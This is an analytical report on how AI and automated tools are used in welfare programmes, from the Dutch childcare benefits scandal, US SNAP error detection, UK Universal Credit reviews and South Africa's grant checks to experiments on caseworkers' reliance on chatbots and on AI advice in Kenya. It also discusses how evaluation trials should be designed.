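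The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by risk. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but did not see why they had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

The authority also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay their entire benefit over small errors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a few weeks later. The inquiry also criticised legislators and the courts, so the model was only one cause of the harm.

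Robodebt shows what can happen when nobody checks a calculation, but the Dutch case suggests that adding a human reviewer may not be enough. An official who sees a high score without a reason knows to be suspicious of a family but not which fact to check, so almost any irregularity in the file could seem to confirm the score.

### US states look for errors in food aid

Several US states have recently bought AI tools to find mistakes in SNAP cases, because those mistakes will soon cost them money. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of it. The charges begin in October 2027, and nine states have already won an exemption because their error rates are low (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). Blake cites a Brookings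 estimate that 35 states could have to pay if their rates stayed at 2025 levels.

A small change in a state's SNAP payment error rate can greatly change how much the state owes. Michigan's rate was 9.89% in fiscal year 2025, and McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, says the state could owe $300 million. A state's share of the cost rises from 10% to 15% once its error rate reaches 10%, so Michigan could have owed about $450 million if its rate had been 0.11 percentage points higher.

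The tools give staff different kinds of output:

| Where | What staff receive | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Possible errors or inconsistencies in a case awaiting approval | An eligibility specialist checks the case and makes the decision |
| Nevada | Risk scores for possible errors across the state's SNAP cases | Workers check the riskiest cases first |
| A policy chatbot described by GovExec (2026) | A plain-language answer about the rules, with sources and suggested next steps | The caseworker applies the answer to the client's case |

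West Virginia has bought the same technology as Nevada and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have said that the tools assist staff and don't replace them, but this doesn't show how much the tools influence decisions. Published results are limited. Blake reports that Michigan's tool, MiCARA, reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, which is less than $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. In Nevada, the vendor SAS said its system helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. The state says no one has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed because of the system.

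An invented example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain an error, and a tool flags 70 of those along with 15% of the other 900. Staff would see 205 flags, 135 of them on correct applications. If they accepted a third of the false flags, 45 families would get a wrong decision because of the tool. If they looked only at flagged cases, they would miss the other 30 errors, some of which could be underpayments.

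The new charges could also lead states to overlook some of these mistakes. The main error rate covers people who receive too much or too little, while the government separately measures how often states turn away eligible people. A caseworker who ignores a correct warning and overpays a family adds to the state's error rate, but one who follows a false warning and refuses an eligible family does not, so a manager worried about the charge has more reason to discourage the first mistake. There is no evidence yet that this has changed how staff use the tools. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan raises a similar concern in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), asking what evidence the state has that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

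Michigan's earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. MiCARA does a different job, checking for errors before staff approve a case, so MiDAS's failure isn't evidence that MiCARA is inaccurate. But a bad tool can harm many people before an agency notices, so the state should now publish the share of MiCARA's flags that are false.

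### Choosing which British claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been running a live test of a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. For each selected claim, a member of staff asks the claimant for evidence, such as bank statements, and the staff member, not the model, decides whether the payment is right.

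This arrangement gives staff new evidence to judge, unlike the unexplained scores given to Dutch officials. Selection can still harm claimants, because those who fail to respond can lose the benefit, and some will struggle to produce the documents. If the model selects one group more often than its error rate justifies, careful reviewers can correct the decisions but can't prevent the extra reviews. The department's own assessment of an earlier model, which picked out requests for Universal Credit advances, found a version of this problem, with significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

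Reviews can also make a poor model look successful. If staff examine only the claims the model selects, they will find errors among those claims and none elsewhere. The department would also have to review a random sample of other claims to learn whether the model finds errors more often than chance.

### Automated vetting in South Africa

The checks for South Africa's grant went further than the American and British tools because they largely determined who would be paid. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. To decide whether an applicant qualifies, the social security agency compares the applicant's details with government databases and asks banks whether more than R624 entered the applicant's accounts that month. These checks are data matching and need not involve AI.

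The bank check counts every deposit as income, so a woman who receives R700 on a neighbour's behalf can lose her R370 grant. The databases are often out of date, and a person can appear on the student-aid or unemployment-insurance records long after leaving the scheme.

A think tank and a grassroots movement, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. Twala found the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable, and noted that the agency had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. He concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money.

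Errors were hard to correct. Claimants could appeal only online, and the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not included in their application. The government conceded this. At the appeal hearing in August 2026, its lawyer said that a rejected applicant learns the reason and can correct the relevant database. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants responsible for the government's own records.

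The scale of the errors is uncertain. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants' lawyer put wrongful exclusions by the databases at up to 33%. The lawyer also said that the agency receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99% of them, a rate he called a "massive red flag". The refusal rate could mean that nearly all the original decisions were right, or that the appeals repeated the same faulty checks. Because claimants could not add evidence, the rate is a poor guide to which decisions were correct.

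Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect. The same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so the fall doesn't measure the checks' mistakes.

The government's strongest argument is scale. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that the online system lets the department reach 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand, and that payments would stop if the court made the department redesign the checks. Daily Maverick (2026) quotes the department as calling bank verification one of the "most effective and accurate mechanisms" for finding out an applicant's means. Staff may well be unable to check every application, but the agency could use the automated checks to approve people quickly and have staff review refusals, or at least let refused applicants explain a deposit.

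The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the case by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

None of these programmes has published figures on how often staff follow wrong advice or reject right advice. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which measured how a chatbot's accuracy affects the people who use it to answer questions about SNAP.

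The trial recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They help people apply for benefits but don't decide the applications. They had four years' experience on average, and most have to cover many programmes besides SNAP, so they can't be experts in every rule.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The researchers based the questions on federal records of errors in real SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, experienced SNAP auditors revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. Only adults who are over 60 or legally disabled can do this, so a caseworker has to know the rule and notice the client's age and disability status.

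The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had collected these suggestions beforehand from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For each question, they picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, if there was a usable one, the most plausible incorrect suggestion. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 24 correct suggestions out of 45 (53%) to all 45. They asked all the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools.

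| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain over no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8.1 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24.2 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27.3 points |

Caseworkers would have scored 20% to 25% by guessing. Even the poor chatbots improved their accuracy, and the best ones raised it by more than half. This is augmentation but not synergy, because caseworkers who followed every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, about 20 points more than they did.

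To measure the effect of a single suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had both a right and a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than average.

| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| The 20 hard questions | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

On easy questions, which at least 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. This is the most worrying result in the experiment, because caseworkers gave up answers that most of them knew. It is also one of the least precise, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers decided which questions counted as easy after seeing the unaided group's results. On average, about 16 people in that group answered each question, so a question could count as easy partly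 because several of them guessed correctly. In that case, some of the apparent fall would have happened without any bad advice.

### How the same caseworkers relied too much and too little

The caseworkers did not record an answer before seeing the suggestion, so the experiment can't show who changed their mind, but comparing the groups gives a rough estimate of over-reliance. Without a suggestion, 38% of answers to the 35 questions were right, compared with 18% to 19% when the suggestion was wrong. Assuming that wrong suggestions never led anyone to the right answer, caseworkers who saw them missed about half of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

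Caseworkers under-relied on correct suggestions. They still got 27 of every 100 answers wrong when given one, compared with 62 without one. Assuming correct suggestions never led anyone to abandon a correct answer, caseworkers failed to use about 44% of the suggestions that would have corrected them. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, up from 22% on their own.

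Someone who follows most advice without being able to tell which of it is right will make both errors, accepting many wrong suggestions and rejecting some right ones. Caseworkers said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They also could not judge the chatbot's overall accuracy. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better on the test.

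Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate scored higher, whatever its true accuracy. But in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Trust helped the caseworkers because more than half of those with a chatbot had one that was right at least 96% of the time, and even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the caseworkers.

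Gosciak and colleagues call the gap between caseworkers and the better chatbots the "AI underreliance plateau". By their account, caseworkers' accuracy begins to lag once the chatbot is right about 80% of the time, and the gap is clearest above 90%. They think the cause is a lack of trust. But the gap would also grow if caseworkers treated suggestions from good and bad chatbots in exactly the same way. If a chatbot is right with probability p, the rates for the 35 questions give:

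caseworkers' accuracy = 72.9% × p + 18.5% × (1 − p)

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy by this formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| 100% | 73% | 27 points |

Every 10-point improvement in the chatbot's accuracy raises the caseworkers' accuracy by only about five points. Caseworkers who keep ignoring the same share of its advice will fall further behind as it improves, even if they don't become more suspicious of it.

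The gap is well established, but whether caseworkers' accuracy stops rising is less clear. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 3.1 points higher than those with middling ones. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 10 points for this difference, so the results fit a plateau and a steady rise about equally well.

### Which error costs clients more

The researchers argue that caseworkers ignoring correct suggestions is a much larger problem than wrong advice, and the arithmetic supports them when the tool is accurate. The experiment grew out of a real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, which answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. If caseworkers used a tool that accurate on 1,000 questions like the study's 35, they would see 850 correct suggestions and still get about 230 of those questions wrong. The 150 wrong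 suggestions would lead them to miss about 29 questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Overall, they would get about 647 questions right, compared with 380 without the tool.

A caseworker who ignores a correct suggestion usually gives the client the same answer she would have given without the chatbot, but one who follows a wrong suggestion can leave the client worse off than if there had been no chatbot. An organisation could reasonably accept 29 such cases in return for almost 300 better answers, but it should not assume that the clients who are harmed are also the ones who benefit. If the tool's errors are concentrated among, say, self-employed people or recent immigrants, those groups could lose from a tool that helps most clients. The experiment varied the age and gender of imaginary clients and found no effect on caseworkers' accuracy, but it did not test whether a working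 chatbot makes more mistakes about some groups.

### How far the results apply

The chatbot's benefits are likely to be smaller at work than in the experiment. Caseworkers in the experiment did not have to write a prompt, so they could not leave out a fact that the chatbot needed, as many people did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. They also had the right answer listed among four or five options. When the researchers gave Nava's chatbot open-ended versions of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. Even under the experiment's easier conditions, the chatbot didn't save time, as the median time per question was 37 seconds with it and 38 without.

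Other features of the experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, and caseworkers could not look anything up, whereas at work they could check a doubtful answer in the policy manual or with a colleague. The ban on other tools also lowered the unaided group's score, which makes the chatbot look more useful than it would be if caseworkers also had a good manual.

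Attention is harder to judge. About 37% of participants failed a mid-test check that required careful reading. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work. The results were similar without them. But people could be more careful, or more hurried, in a paid job with a client waiting than in an online test.

The experiment did not follow any clients, so it can't show whether better answers led more eligible families to receive food aid. Clients may not act on good advice, and the agency may still mishandle their applications. The results also don't transfer directly to the state employees who receive fraud warnings or error flags. Those employees specialise in fewer programmes and have more training, so they may gain less from advice and be better at spotting mistakes. They also work under the threat of the new federal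 charges, which nonprofit caseworkers don't face. Equally accurate advice could therefore lead to different decisions in different offices, as with the risk scores that child-protection staff use.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is, which could help them decide how often to follow it, or showing the exact policy passage behind each answer, which could help them spot wrong answers. The researchers are now testing whether such citations make caseworkers more accurate.

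## What should be known before AI is used to address poverty

The caseworker experiment showed that a chatbot can improve answers to questions about food aid, but it did not show whether any family got more to eat. US states are buying AI tools without knowing whether they have that effect. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether agencies should find this out while they use AI, find it out beforehand, or keep AI out of some decisions.

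### Three positions on timing

J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, wants governments to evaluate AI tools as they introduce them. Its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) argues that a tool's effects depend partly on behaviour and incentives that are hard to predict, so only a trial in real conditions can show whether people's lives improve. Waiting to introduce these tools can also leave people without help. Dalberg's *Smarter systems, higher stakes* (2026) cites an estimate that $140 billion in US federal benefits goes unclaimed each year, partly because the rules and paperwork are complicated. In Togo, according to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, algorithms that analysed satellite and phone data made it possible to target cash payments quickly and cheaply during the COVID-19 pandemic.

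In *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a University of Michigan white paper based on a workshop of nearly 30 researchers, Lein, Borah and colleagues call for researchers to design AI tools with poor communities and test them rigorously for unintended harm. They are hopeful that AI could predict evictions or guide people to food and shelter, but they worry that developers who have never been poor will misunderstand what users need. In Eric Shaw's *When AI Meets Poverty*, one of them, Rada Mihalcea, gives the example of models that interpret images, which do worse on pictures from lower-income settings. People who live with a problem may also spot faults that no accuracy test covers. Families who share one phone, for instance, could miss a text message that gives them a week to send a payslip.

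Some welfare-rights critics would keep AI out of decisions about who gets help. AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* says that harm has persisted even where agencies took the best available precautions, and that some of it was irreversible. The harm can also be widespread, because one faulty rule can affect everyone it applies to at once. As The Nation's *We All Hate AI* puts it, a human bureaucrat "can destroy only so many lives in a day". TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* (2024) urged governments to change course before AI became an accepted way to make key decisions about poor people.

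Much of this disagreement depends on whether mistakes can be corrected and what would happen without the tool. J-PAL's approach is hardest to defend when claimants can't opt out and could lose their food money during the trial. Its critics have the weakest case when the existing process misses many eligible people and the tool would only add recipients.

Keeping AI out would also mean removing systems that agencies already use. The Nation cites a TechTonic Justice finding that every US state uses AI to determine eligibility for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. However, TechTonic's definition of AI includes quite simple automation. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks begin next year, and states are using AI for some of the extra work.

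### When people receive the advice directly

A chatbot can also advise poor people directly, with no caseworker to catch its mistakes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis, David Holtz and colleagues report on a field experiment with an AI adviser for business owners in Kenya. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

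MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a trial of 640 owners of small businesses, such as farms and car washes, that ran from May to November 2023. Half could message a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest received a business training guide. Four in five of the owners had never used generative AI.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which often cost them more than they earned from new customers. Stronger owners tended to choose ideas that suited their business. For example, one car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

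The researchers conclude that AI amplifies the owner's judgement. This is plausible, but they randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions owners followed. Weaker owners may have cut prices because they couldn't afford to try anything else. The comparison group also had a training guide, so some of the 10% gap could reflect help that weaker owners missed rather than harm from the AI.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, a programme could raise total income while making the poorest people poorer, and evaluators who looked only at the total would judge it a success. Suppose one owner earns 20,000 shillings a month and another earns 60,000. If the first loses 10% and the second gains 15%, their combined income rises from 80,000 to 87,000 shillings, but the poorer owner has 2,000 less each month.

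AI doesn't always help stronger performers more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service staff at Alibaba, found a pattern suggesting that AI can narrow performance gaps. The assistant in that experiment suggested text during conversations with customers, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to tackle and which idea to try. A benefits chatbot could involve either kind of task. Advising someone whether to take extra shifts and risk losing a benefit requires much more judgement than giving the income limit for a programme.

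To learn who gains and who loses, researchers would have to choose the groups in advance, for example by income, language or disability, and recruit enough people in each. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Researchers could also test ways to protect weaker users, such as human coaching. Holtz told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that coaches help people use AI advice, and that the Kenyan adviser cost only a few dollars per person. A coach would cost more, so a trial should compare the adviser alone, the coach alone and both together.

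### Language, literacy and trust

The Kenyan owners could read the advice, but people who read poorly, or who speak a language the model handles badly, may find it harder to notice a mistake. Lein and colleagues note that models perform best in English, and Dalberg warns that people with limited English or literacy may struggle with AI tools for getting credit. Some remedies tested on other users may not help these users, since someone listening to an answer on a basic phone can't click on its source. People may also trust AI too little and ignore good advice because public services have let them down before.

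The closest evidence on direct advice is mixed. J-PAL reports that sending pregnant women in Kenya informational messages and giving them an AI-powered helpdesk improved their knowledge, preparation for birth, and the care they and their babies received. The women got both, so this doesn't show how much the AI contributed. In the United States, a chatbot for students about to start university raised on-time enrolment in one setting but helped only some students in another.

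A trial in Tanzania is testing an AI voice adviser that answers questions in Kiswahili. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* describes four groups, which receive digital training, the adviser, both or neither. Those with the adviser got five free calls a month for six months. Innovations for Poverty Action expects results in 2027. Anderson (2026) registered a trial of a customised language model for entrepreneurs, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, that was due to end in November 2026. These trials may show whether an adviser improves people's finances or businesses. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers would also have to check the AI's answers.

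A more direct test would give people the same right and wrong answers in their first or second language, spoken or written, and ask which they would act on. The researchers would correct every wrong answer before anyone could use it. For example, if people accepted more wrong answers when they heard them than when they read them, a voice service would need a different safeguard from a written one, such as a quick transfer to a person.

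### Better decisions that may not reach patients

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that can be a sign of a heart defect. She says an AI tool that double-checks her work helped her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, so they often have no senior colleague to ask.

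The tool, AI Consult, runs in Penda Health clinics. It checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer can choose to open, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version worked only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. But when the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, carried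 out the study.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

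After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the result because the groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the comparison group's. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial doesn't establish one.

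Written records did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the experts judged what officers had written, and the tool prompts officers to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, but officers could have learned either to treat patients better or to fill in the missing details that set off alerts.

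The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved neutral or unsafe alerts, so at least 634 were unjustified responses to good advice. Under-reliance was therefore probably the bigger problem, and it may have limited what patients gained. But 98% of patients in the comparison group avoided treatment failure, so even perfect use of the tool could have improved this result only slightly.

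The tool still looks cheap enough to be worth studying further. It cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The researchers found no sign that it caused serious harm but could not rule out rare harms. They estimated that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

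Better advice can fail to change results when an institution can't act on it. J-PAL describes a machine-learning tool in India that identified tax fraud more accurately than existing methods but did not increase tax collection, partly because official procedures made its recommendations difficult to use. A benefits office could have the same problem if a chatbot correctly told a client to apply but the application then sat unread for two months.

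Research on benefits advice still lacks a study that follows clients after they receive it. Researchers could randomly assign caseworkers to use a chatbot or their usual sources, then check three months later how many eligible clients were receiving food aid, how much they received and how often they had skipped meals. If caseworkers gave better answers but clients received no more aid, the agency might do more good by spending the chatbot money on processing applications.

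### How many cases a trial would need

Such a trial should also measure whether staff catch the errors that would harm claimants. Suppose an agency wants to know whether showing the relevant rule beside each recommendation lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (5% significance). The number of wrong recommendations it needs in each group is:

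n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95. Staff also have to work through the cases in which the tool is right, so the total depends on how often it is wrong. The last column accounts for each worker making many of the decisions.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Cases per group | Cases per group, allowing for clustering |
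|---|---|---|
| 20% | 475 | about 710 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 2,850 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 14,250 |

Clustering matters because one worker's decisions resemble each other. A caseworker who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next, so ten decisions by one person tell researchers less than one decision each by ten people. Researchers multiply the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

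Here m is the number of wrong recommendations each worker sees, and ρ measures how alike one worker's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different workers' decisions) to 1 (identical). The table uses a design effect of 1.5, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed when planning the Nairobi trial. An agency would have the same design effect if each worker saw six wrong recommendations and ρ were 0.1. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, a worker would see six wrong recommendations in 120 cases, and each group would need 24 workers. With 12 workers handling 240 cases each, the total number of cases would be the same, but the design effect would rise to 2.1 and the trial would be too small. People differ a good deal in how readily they follow advice, so ρ could well be higher than 0.1.

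The calculation is for a large effect. Detecting a smaller one, or checking whether staff reject correct advice, would take many more cases, as in the trial of new wording. One county could still test whether staff catch errors, but measuring rare harms to claimants might require data from several states.

By the time a trial ends, the agency may be using a different model. IDinsight acknowledges that rigorous evaluations take months or years, and both Kenyan trials tested models that are now old. Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by separately reporting how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. An agency could then combine those rates with a new model's accuracy to predict how well staff would perform when using it. The prediction would fail if the new model's mistakes were harder to spot, so the agency should repeat a small test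 of staff after each major update.

### Whether wrongly refused people appeal

Without knowing what share of wrongly refused people appeal, we can't tell from the number of appeals in South Africa how many wrongly refused people did not appeal.

The AI Now Institute proposes that agencies using AI should tell people what the AI decided or recommended, what personal information it used, and how to correct that information and appeal to a human. To test whether this leads more wrongly refused people to appeal, an agency could randomly send refused applicants either its usual letter or one with these details. An independent panel, like the one proposed for regulators, would then check a random sample from each group for wrong refusals.

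Suppose one refusal in ten is wrong and the new notice doubles the appeal rate among wrongly refused people from 10% to 20%. Detecting this would take about 200 wrongly refused people per group, so the panel would have to re-examine about 2,000 refusals in each group. That is a lot of work, but the agency could then pay families whose wrongful refusals would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If most wrongly refused people still didn't appeal, the agency would need to check refusals itself instead of waiting for appeals.

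### What to require before each use

The evidence an agency needs before adopting a tool depends on how it could affect people who never agreed to its use. The table lists a reasonable minimum for three uses.

| Use | Findings to require first | Where the positions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that staff or claimants can ignore | The tool is accurate on local cases in every language it will use, and the weakest users do no worse with it than with the help they had before | Whether to look for harm to weaker users before launch or during it |
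| Triage, meaning the choice of whose case staff check or handle first | The tool finds errors or urgent needs more often than random selection, and eligible people don't lose benefits because of extra checks or delays | Whether an agency can learn this safely in a live programme |
| Decisions on eligibility | The tool wrongly refuses fewer people than the current process, staff catch most of its remaining errors, and wrongly refused people are paid before they go without food | Whether any evidence would be enough |

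J-PAL's approach is reasonable for advice if the trial starts with volunteers who can get help elsewhere. The Kenyan experiment shows why researchers must look for harm to weaker users from the beginning. Lein and colleagues add that the people affected can help decide which outcomes to measure, which a trial can't settle by itself. For example, a benefits agency might count completed applications, while claimants might care more about whether they can pay the rent on time.

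Triage can cost claimants money even when staff make every decision, as in the British reviews, and claimants ranked low may wait longer. An agency should check a random sample of cases and publish the results for different groups, because a tool could find more errors overall while repeatedly selecting people whose claims are correct.

An agency can start testing an eligibility tool without risk to claimants by running it on real cases and hiding its output from staff. This would show how often the tool wrongly refuses people, but not how staff would respond to its recommendations. A cautious next step is to let the tool approve claims and have staff handle the rest, as suggested for South Africa's grant. The tool's mistakes would then mostly cost the agency money, as long as honest families didn't have to repay overpayments and those sent to a caseworker didn't wait longer than before.

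J-PAL's support for the cash payments in Togo suggests that it would accept some automated decisions about who gets help. The AI Now Institute says local governments should avoid them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate, and that people who receive benefits should have a meaningful say in the answer. Recipients can learn from a trial how many families a tool would wrongly refuse, but the trial cannot determine how many wrongful refusals they should accept in return for faster payments to everyone else.
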